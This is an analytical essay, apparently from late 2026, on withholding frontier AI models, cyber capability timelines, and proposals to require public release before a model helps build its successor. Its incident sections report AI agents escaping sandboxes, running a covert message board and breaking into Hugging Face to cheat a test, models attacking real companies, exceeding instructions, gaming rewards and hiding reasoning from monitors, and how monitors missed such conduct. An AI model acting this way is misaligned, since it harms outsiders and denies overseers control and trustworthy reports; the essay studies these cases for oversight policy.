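On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a chosen group. Sol was the strongest of the three. A syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit said that there were 20 initial partners and that the government had approved their names. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company shared the partners' names with the government, which had asked for the limited release.

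OpenAI agreed, but said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default". It argued that restricting access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and promised general release "in the coming weeks". An executive order President Trump signed earlier in June gave the government and AI companies 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

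OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide release, but its objection is sound for its own model Terra. It describes Terra as half the price of GPT-5.5 and roughly as capable. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, so restricting Terra kept very little new ability from attackers. The objection is harder to judge for Sol, which found weaknesses in two web browsers in OpenAI's tests but did not turn them into a complete working attack. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

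The two companies also learned different things from their programmes. Anthropic used its first partners to find flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Researchers can test safeguards against misuse without customers, by hiring people and running programs to attack them, and OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for such attacks. Whether legitimate users can still get their work done depends on what that work is, so a preview is a good way to measure it, though 20 partners will miss many kinds of ordinary work.

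### How long the ability stayed scarce

Withholding a model helps only until others have the same ability. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to fully control, and it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

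Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported an initial count of two. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

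AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because a gap at least as wide as six successes against three could appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two models were equally good.

The research group Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a combination of about 15 cyber benchmarks. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. That would put GPT-5.5 four or five months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. The ranges overlap, but Epoch's estimate suggests that Mythos Preview kept some of its advantage after 30 April.

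Models with published weights took longer. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them trailed the leading private models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On short tasks GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its US government counterpart, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July, was still significantly less capable than the newest private ones.

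A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would end between early August and early November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, so an independent test would be better evidence.

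| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of roughly this ability | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | 0 |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5's customers, under OpenAI's safeguards | 23 days at most |
| 9 June | Fable 5's customers, with classifiers blocking most cyber work | 9 weeks |
| About 28 August | Anyone able to run GLM-5.3, with no lasting safeguards | about 20 weeks |

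Restricting one model therefore kept the ability scarce for somewhere between three and 20 weeks after the announcement, depending mostly on how well OpenAI's safeguards kept attackers from using GPT-5.5. Developers who hold back a model also cannot count on rivals to avoid developing this ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so rivals gain it without aiming for it.

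### What the restriction changed

If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely in testing, the outcome would almost certainly have been worse. GPT-5.5 would still have come out in April, so p, the chance of release anyway, was close to 1, far above the break-even value of 0.30 in the invented example. The partners would also have lost their head start on repairs.

The comparison with releasing the model to everyone in April is much closer. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 by 30 April, the restriction protected open-source software for about three weeks, during which maintainers patched fewer than 75 serious flaws. If GPT-5.5's safeguards held and the ability stayed scarce until the end of August, maintainers had much longer. Even if they had patched ten times as many flaws by then, they would have fixed fewer than 750 of the estimated 3,900, or less than a fifth.

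Large partners probably did better because they control their own code and can pay people to fix it, as Mozilla did. The May update doesn't give the number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had fixed. The restriction probably prevented some attacks, but slow repairs reduced the benefit of the extra time. Paying maintainers to repair software would probably have added more protection than keeping the model restricted for another month.

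A longer delay also has diminishing value because the best models keep improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, by the end of a four-month delay, the best models can handle tasks almost twice as long as when it began.

Uren (2026) went further in June, arguing that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He was probably a few months early. GLM-5.2 had come close to Mythos at spotting flaws in outside tests, but a real attack also has to exploit them, and GLM-5.2 was well behind in AISI's simulations, which include that step. Aspen Digital reports that the security company XBOW similarly thought GLM-5.2 would have been another Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

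### What the chosen users could learn, and who was left out

A partner that wants to repair its own software has little reason to trick the model into misbehaving. Anthropic therefore learned a lot from Glasswing about software flaws but much less about how the public would attack its safeguards. It relied instead on a weaker public model and on thousands of hours of attacks by its staff, outside companies and the American and British governments to learn about that. The attackers did not find a way to unlock the model's cyber abilities broadly, but the Amazon bypass surfaced within three days of release.

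Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner. If partners had used Fable 5 with its safeguards on for a few weeks, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-5.6, they might have found the bypass before the public had access and before the government felt it had to act.

The choice of partners also drew criticism. In April, Big Technology asked in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* who benefits when a few companies that already dominate the industry get the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group included few members from power, water, healthcare and communications. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools. Its two partner groups together had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

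Anthropic replies that a few organisations maintain software that many others depend on. It estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, so one repair at such a partner protects far more people than one at a single hospital. This justifies the order in which Anthropic gave access, but those repairs don't protect software that a hospital wrote for itself, or a water company that takes months to install updates. In October Anthropic expanded an application scheme with three levels of access, which qualifying security professionals can join without being chosen as Glasswing partners. One critic, the newsletter Tech Trenches, claims that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day of its announcement. This claim needs confirming. If it is true, the restriction protected much less than the dates above suggest.

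### The cost to Anthropic and the size of the danger

According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June. Answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI on 21 October, he wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He also said the four months gave many companies time to prepare, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

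The dates partly support him. GPT-5.5 was on sale by the end of April, so by June Anthropic had lost at least some of its advantage without ever offering the model to most customers. But a company can still use a model it withholds from customers, so Anthropic probably gave up more in sales than in research progress. Big Technology raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public anyway, in which case it gave up even less by waiting. Amodei also wrote this five days before Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares.

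Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly coincided with product launches and fundraising, and that outsiders cannot check its delays, including its decision in November to hold back some newer models from general release. It admits that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings deliberately. The pattern is a good reason to want outside evidence of the danger.

Some evidence about Mythos Preview's abilities comes from outside Anthropic. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi, who thought open release would have been chaos, conceded in April that he was taking Anthropic's word for it. AISI then ran its own tests and found a clear step up from earlier models. In June Epoch AI weighed the public evidence, including sceptics' common point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a real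 and large advance in exploiting software flaws.

The lack of visible disruption after GPT-5.5's launch is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI had its own safeguards, defenders had been patching since before April, and unnoticed break-ins go unreported for months, if they are ever reported. The lack of disruption does count against the worst predictions, because a model that let anyone cause immediate chaos should have produced some sign of it by June.

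## Harm caused during testing and internal use in 2026

The invented example counts harm from a restricted system only if that system, or an equivalent one, reaches full use, which assumes that testing affects nobody outside the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, rejects this assumption in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. It points out that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before the public has access to it. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may secretly misuse it, and an agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training.

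Withdrawing a model from customers stops them from misusing it, but someone can still steal it even if the company only stores it. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, secure their models earlier, monitor them inside the company and tell the public more. It still considers testing before release necessary. METR was describing risks in 2025, before agents being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outsiders' systems in 2026.

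### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

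The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the extra days of intrusion didn't raise any agent's score.

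Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They used login details that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They also took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI says the agents also broke into its research systems but did not affect its products or its customers' data.

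When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board and accidentally cleared it while making repairs. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

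OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, but not that of the agents in these tests. It therefore supervised models helping engineers with ordinary work more closely than models practising attacks with their usual safeguards removed.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and built stricter sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, and report on this in *Brief independent investigation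 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that models had entered the systems of three organisations across six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records the review had missed. In September, it reported that a wider search of roughly 481 million records had found no others as serious.

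| Model under test | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
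| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the access open. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It took a harsher view in September, after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also looked lucky, because it continued in most replays.

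The earliest of the three incidents in the first disclosure dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything. In supervised deployment, users complain, as they did within days about GPT-4o's flattery, but people accidentally harmed by a test do not know about the test, so the developer has to watch for the harm.

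Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and some of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because falsely telling a model that it has no internet access can mislead it.

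Testers cannot always isolate a system tightly. In August the UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, counts 80 at that company alone. This is a plaintiff's count and may include minor cases.

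### Before and after a pause at OpenAI

The long-running model that OpenAI described on 20 July comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI had withdrawn the model from its staff and later restored it under closer monitoring.

In one case, an OpenAI model was competing on a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

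Earlier tests had missed three problems. This model kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas previous models usually gave up. It also took steps that looked acceptable individually but added up to something its supervisors would have refused, so checking single actions was not enough. OpenAI's models also became worse at remembering their instructions as a task grew longer, which a short test could not reveal.

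Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, including an attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

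This is fair evidence that a pause and closer monitoring helped, but OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. The model might also have behaved better in the replays by chance. The case doesn't clearly favour real use over testing either, because the GitHub post happened during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation. A long task in a realistic setting, followed by someone reviewing the record, exposed the fault. A better test could have provided both, but it would also have needed better isolation.

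OpenAI also did not apply the lesson widely. By the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had probably restored this model under its new monitoring, but it ran the cyber tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

### What exposure during testing adds to the cost of restriction

In the invented example, the expected harm from restricting a system is 7p, where p is the chance of release anyway. That figure is too low if testing or internal use can hurt outsiders. Let t be the extra harm to expect from the additional testing and internal use that restriction brings. The cost of restricting is then 7p + t, and the break-even chance is

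(2.1 − t) / 7.

If the extra testing does as much harm as the supervised trial, t is 0.1 and the break-even chance falls only from 0.30 to about 0.29. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even chance is about 0.16. Once t is above 2.1, permitting is the better choice even if nobody would ever release the restricted system.

Unrecoverable harm matters more. A 1% chance of a 10,000-unit disaster when a flawed system first reaches real users added 10 units to the expected cost of permitting, for a total of 12.1. It added only 7p to the cost of restricting, for a total of 14p, because further testing finds 30% of the flaws first. The break-even chance therefore rose to about 0.86, which was the strongest case for restriction. But if further testing carries the same 1% chance of disaster, and that chance is still counted only once, restricting costs 10 + 7p, permitting still costs 12.1,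 and the break-even chance returns to 0.30. Restriction therefore protects better against the worst outcomes only if the tests are contained better than the trial would be.

But t includes only harm that permitting supervised use would avoid, and neither company's incidents fit that description well. OpenAI runs cyber tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it would also run them on a model it was about to release. It had no plans to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says it regularly runs its own tests before release. So permitting supervised use of any of these models might not have prevented any of the break-ins.

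The value of t is probably larger for internal use. A company that is not allowed to sell a model can still use it for its own research for another year, give it access to company servers, and store weights that someone might steal. By contrast, t is close to zero for a car tested on a closed track.

### Better containment or wider release

Most of the companies' evidence supports the view that these incidents are a reason to improve containment rather than to release models. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A company can take either measure without releasing its models.

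OpenAI also replayed the July records with its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandboxes and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a best case, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. In Anthropic's replays, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

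A better test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, whereas in July the agents had been online for 11 days before OpenAI's alert. The isolation had failed again, but the supervision worked. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

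OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's current approach. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them across most settings and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It no longer trusts sandboxes alone to contain a capable model. When staff start using a model, the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and company code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on monitoring. IT之家 adds that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. This process is a staged release within one company, and OpenAI admits that it slows down launches.

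The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They may well be right, but if OpenAI cannot contain a model in its own sandbox, it has reason to train a less reckless model or wait before building a stronger one, and little reason to give the same model to more people. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety evidence before any training run for a stronger model continues.

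Releasing models would help most by reducing secrecy. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, but the reports go privately to a state office, and the law sets no minimum standard for safety practices. One commentator quoted in the article thinks that even the Hugging Face incident would not have been reportable under state laws. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such cases to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers.

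People affected by an accident during testing have a strong claim to know about it, but a disclosure rule would inform them without a public release. Outside inspection can also help. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four independent groups, including METR, deep access to its unreleased models and internal systems. Internal use will still be the hardest part to contain, because a model needs access to the company's code to help write it. Some proposals would therefore limit how far internal models may get ahead of public ones.

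## Proposals to require public release before a model helps build its successor

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were not selling their strongest models, but their researchers were using unreleased models to help develop the next ones. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI builds a better one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that no model can yet do this without people but that models may be able to soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Four people have proposed limits on what a company may do with a new model before testing, studying or releasing it, and Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of Amodei's proposal.

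### Why companies were holding models back

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer think it is safe to release their most capable internal models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the two technical problems in that report. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means getting round their own safeguards. The strongest models have also shown signs of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a false account of it for the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher as telling Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

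Some employees would keep such models internal, and others would stop training new ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions a middle course, offering a strong model only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Axios's sources may not be typical of their colleagues, but both companies have publicly accepted that safety work may delay releases.

Anthropic went furthest. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones, and had delayed giving one of them to all its staff. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Reuters reports that the delay let Anthropic move people into security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.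 Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, the pause on releases will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. If so, the company's stated worry is what customers might do with the models, and that worry alone doesn't stop its own staff from using them.

Other developers kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol in November (Zvi, *AI #196*), and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google since mid-October.

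### How far ahead the internal models are

The best public evidence on the gap between released and unreleased models comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published in November. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, because the public models show one jump, when Mythos arrived, and no other change of pace.

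METR's chart shows models' scores on a capability index called AECI and dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Brinton used the chart to compare internal and public scores for every day from late February to late September. Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview at the start of that period and a model that METR calls Model 4 at the end. The internal models led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was off sale.

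An average of this kind depends on how long each gap lasted as well as how wide it was. If the internal model led by 9 points for 100 days and by 1 point for the next 100, the average would be 5 points.

Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap is about nine weeks of progress. At half that rate, roughly the pace before October 2025, it would have been about four months. The same post finds gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks, for two of the internal models. These smaller gaps are compatible with Brinton's average, which includes the months when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. His period also starts on the day that gap opened, so the average over a longer period would probably be smaller. His data cover one company and end before the pause on releases, which has probably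 widened the gap since.

### What each proposal would require

The proposals differ in what a company must do first and in which uses they restrict.

| Proposal | What must happen first | Use that the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Wang | The company tests the model for a fixed number of days | Internal use |
| Amodei's proposed law | The company waits 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency can extend the wait | Improving future frontier models |
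| Anthropic's own rule | The company waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier | Research on future models, except safety work |
| Jacob Brinton | The company releases the model to the public | Internal research and development |
| Dwarkesh Patel | The model has been in public use for at least 90 days | Building its successor |

At 29 points of progress a year, Anthropic's 14-day wait holds its researchers back by about one point, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would hold them back by five to seven. Brinton's rule would remove an average lead of five points. Patel's rule would set researchers back the most. If release dates stayed the same, they would go from using models about nine weeks ahead of the public ones to using models at least 13 weeks behind the newest public one, a difference of about five months.

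Wang's proposal applies when a model first gets access to a company's code and systems, whatever staff then use it for. METR has also argued for tests at that point. But requiring a number of days of testing does not set a standard that the model has to pass. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More days of the same tests would not have helped much, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that testing a strong model can do harm.

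Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and give people time to study a model before it takes part. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models". Anthropic's wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait and that even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on the next. Unlike a fixed 14-day wait, the legal version would respond to what people learn, because an agency could extend it, as with an adaptive speed limit in economic theory.

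Brinton's rule has no waiting period, so a company could use a model for research on the day it went on sale. He concedes that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself. He favors it because it is clear, protects the companies' revenue and lets the United States keep its lead over China. It also covers safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts. A company that wanted a strong new model to help look for flaws in its monitoring would have to sell the model first.

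### Patel's argument step by step

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast known for long interviews with AI researchers, wants to add public use to Amodei's waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues roughly as follows.

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous thing a company can do with a model, because the successor will be able to do everything the current model can and more. Agents acting unnoticed in the company's data centre could poison the training data of future models or leave weak points in the sandboxes meant to contain them.
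2. Making a model safe for the public is part of the work of making it safe for that job. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch agents sabotaging its successor.
3. So a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should not trust it to build the next one.
4. Without a rule, companies will release less and less of what they use. Release takes legal work, safeguards and extra training in skills such as slide design, which AI research doesn't need. It may also become unpopular as models begin to replace office workers, and customers' payments matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.
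5. Public use would help people find and correct faults in models, alert the public and governments, stop power collecting inside the leading company, and make the race between companies less intense.
6. The law should therefore bar every model from building its successor until it has been in public use for 90 days.

Patel would let companies take the time they need to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only once Fable, the version with more safeguards, was also on sale.

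The first three steps of Patel's argument support a narrower rule than the one he proposes. If a company must not use a model for research until it is safe enough to release, a regulator could require the model to meet the release standard without requiring its release. The case for requiring release therefore depends on the two steps about what companies will do and what public use would achieve. Patel could reply that a company can easily claim a model is ready, whereas selling it lets millions of people test that claim. I think this is a good reason to want outside testers, but they don't have to be the public.

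His prediction that companies will release less is plausible. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes figures that Patel took from a leaked investor letter. According to the letter's estimates, Anthropic's own use makes up about a third of all use of Claude, compared with under a tenth between January and June, and training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up over 70% of its computing. These estimates need confirming, but a company in that position could stop selling its newest model and still keep most of its computers busy.

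### Misuse by the public and misbehaviour in the laboratory

Patel's second step is the most open to criticism. A customer who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen is misusing a model that may have no harmful aims of its own, whereas an agent can misbehave, for example by sabotaging an experiment, without anyone asking it to.

A model might faithfully do what its developer wants but still be fooled by a determined stranger with a clever prompt. It would be unsafe to sell, yet a few hundred vetted researchers might use it without much danger. If such models exist, a model can be safe enough for research without being safe for the public, and the third step fails for them. Another model might refuse every dangerous request but sometimes alter the results of long experiments to hide its own mistakes. It would do well on measures of misuse after public release but would still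 be a bad choice for building its successor.

The second model does not contradict Patel's argument, since he says only that safety in public use is necessary. But it counts against treating 90 days on sale without incident as proof of safety.

Patel's answer on the first model, that a developer can't know it has one, is fair. If the strongest models are hiding their reasoning, as Axios's sources say, a company learns little from seeing no sign of harmful aims. A model that is easy to fool is also a hazard inside a laboratory, because a dishonest employee could exploit it and an agent that reads web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker. The two kinds of safety therefore overlap a lot, but not completely. A filter that spots questions about pathogens has little in common with a monitor that spots a subtle change to training code, so failing to build one is weaker evidence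 about a company's ability to build the other than Patel's bioweapon example implies.

The overlap also exists only if the company applies its safeguards to internal use. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, say companies have often not done this. In that case, the public would be testing Fable while the researchers used Mythos. Requiring companies to run at least the public version's monitoring on their own research would fix part of this problem, even for a model that never went on sale.

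### What 90 days of public use would reveal

Public use would be a good test of how easily a model's safeguards can be bypassed, because so many people would try. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. Businesses would also give the model long programming tasks, which resemble much of everyday AI research. A model that falsifies test results for a bank's engineers would probably do the same to its developer's engineers, and the bank has more reason than the developer to complain in public.

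Patel's concession weakens the case for this requirement. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, nobody outside the company will see how the model behaves when it does that research. Fable 5 already has such a restriction. Zvi explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its safeguards cover frontier model development, biology and hacking, and together interrupt about 5% of ordinary requests.

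If a model sabotages one AI research task in 10,000, the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars implies that someone would have to watch about 30,000 such tasks to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one case. They would then have to recognise it as sabotage. In 90 days, the model could do far more than 30,000 programming tasks for public customers, but it would do almost no AI research tasks if it refuses them.

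The scale of the work also differs. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. Companies that pay by the token could buy a run of that size for about $1,250 at current prices, so a few would.

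AdamYedidia, who otherwise accepts Patel's argument, doubts that a public period without incident would be much evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. This doubt seems right, especially for a model that behaves differently when it suspects that people are watching. Still, barring an accident, 90 days in public should teach a company at least as much as 90 days of waiting, and its staff could study the model during the same period. The case for requiring release therefore depends on whether public use would add enough to that study to outweigh the harm people could do with the model in the meantime.

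If the account of its reasons is right, Anthropic is holding models back because it expects that harm. Public release also puts no cap on the number of users, so it isn't supervised deployment in the usual sense. The middle course in the Axios report would come closer to that. A company could give a new model to a few hundred businesses and research groups for 90 days, let some of them use it for AI research under monitoring, and publish what went wrong. This would give up Patel's aim of letting the whole public see what the companies have, but it would produce better evidence about research use than a public version that refuses to do AI research.

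### The pressure to release and the pressure from rivals

Under Patel's rule, a company with a model it can't safely sell could either leave the model out of its research or put it on sale with weaker safeguards to start the 90 days.

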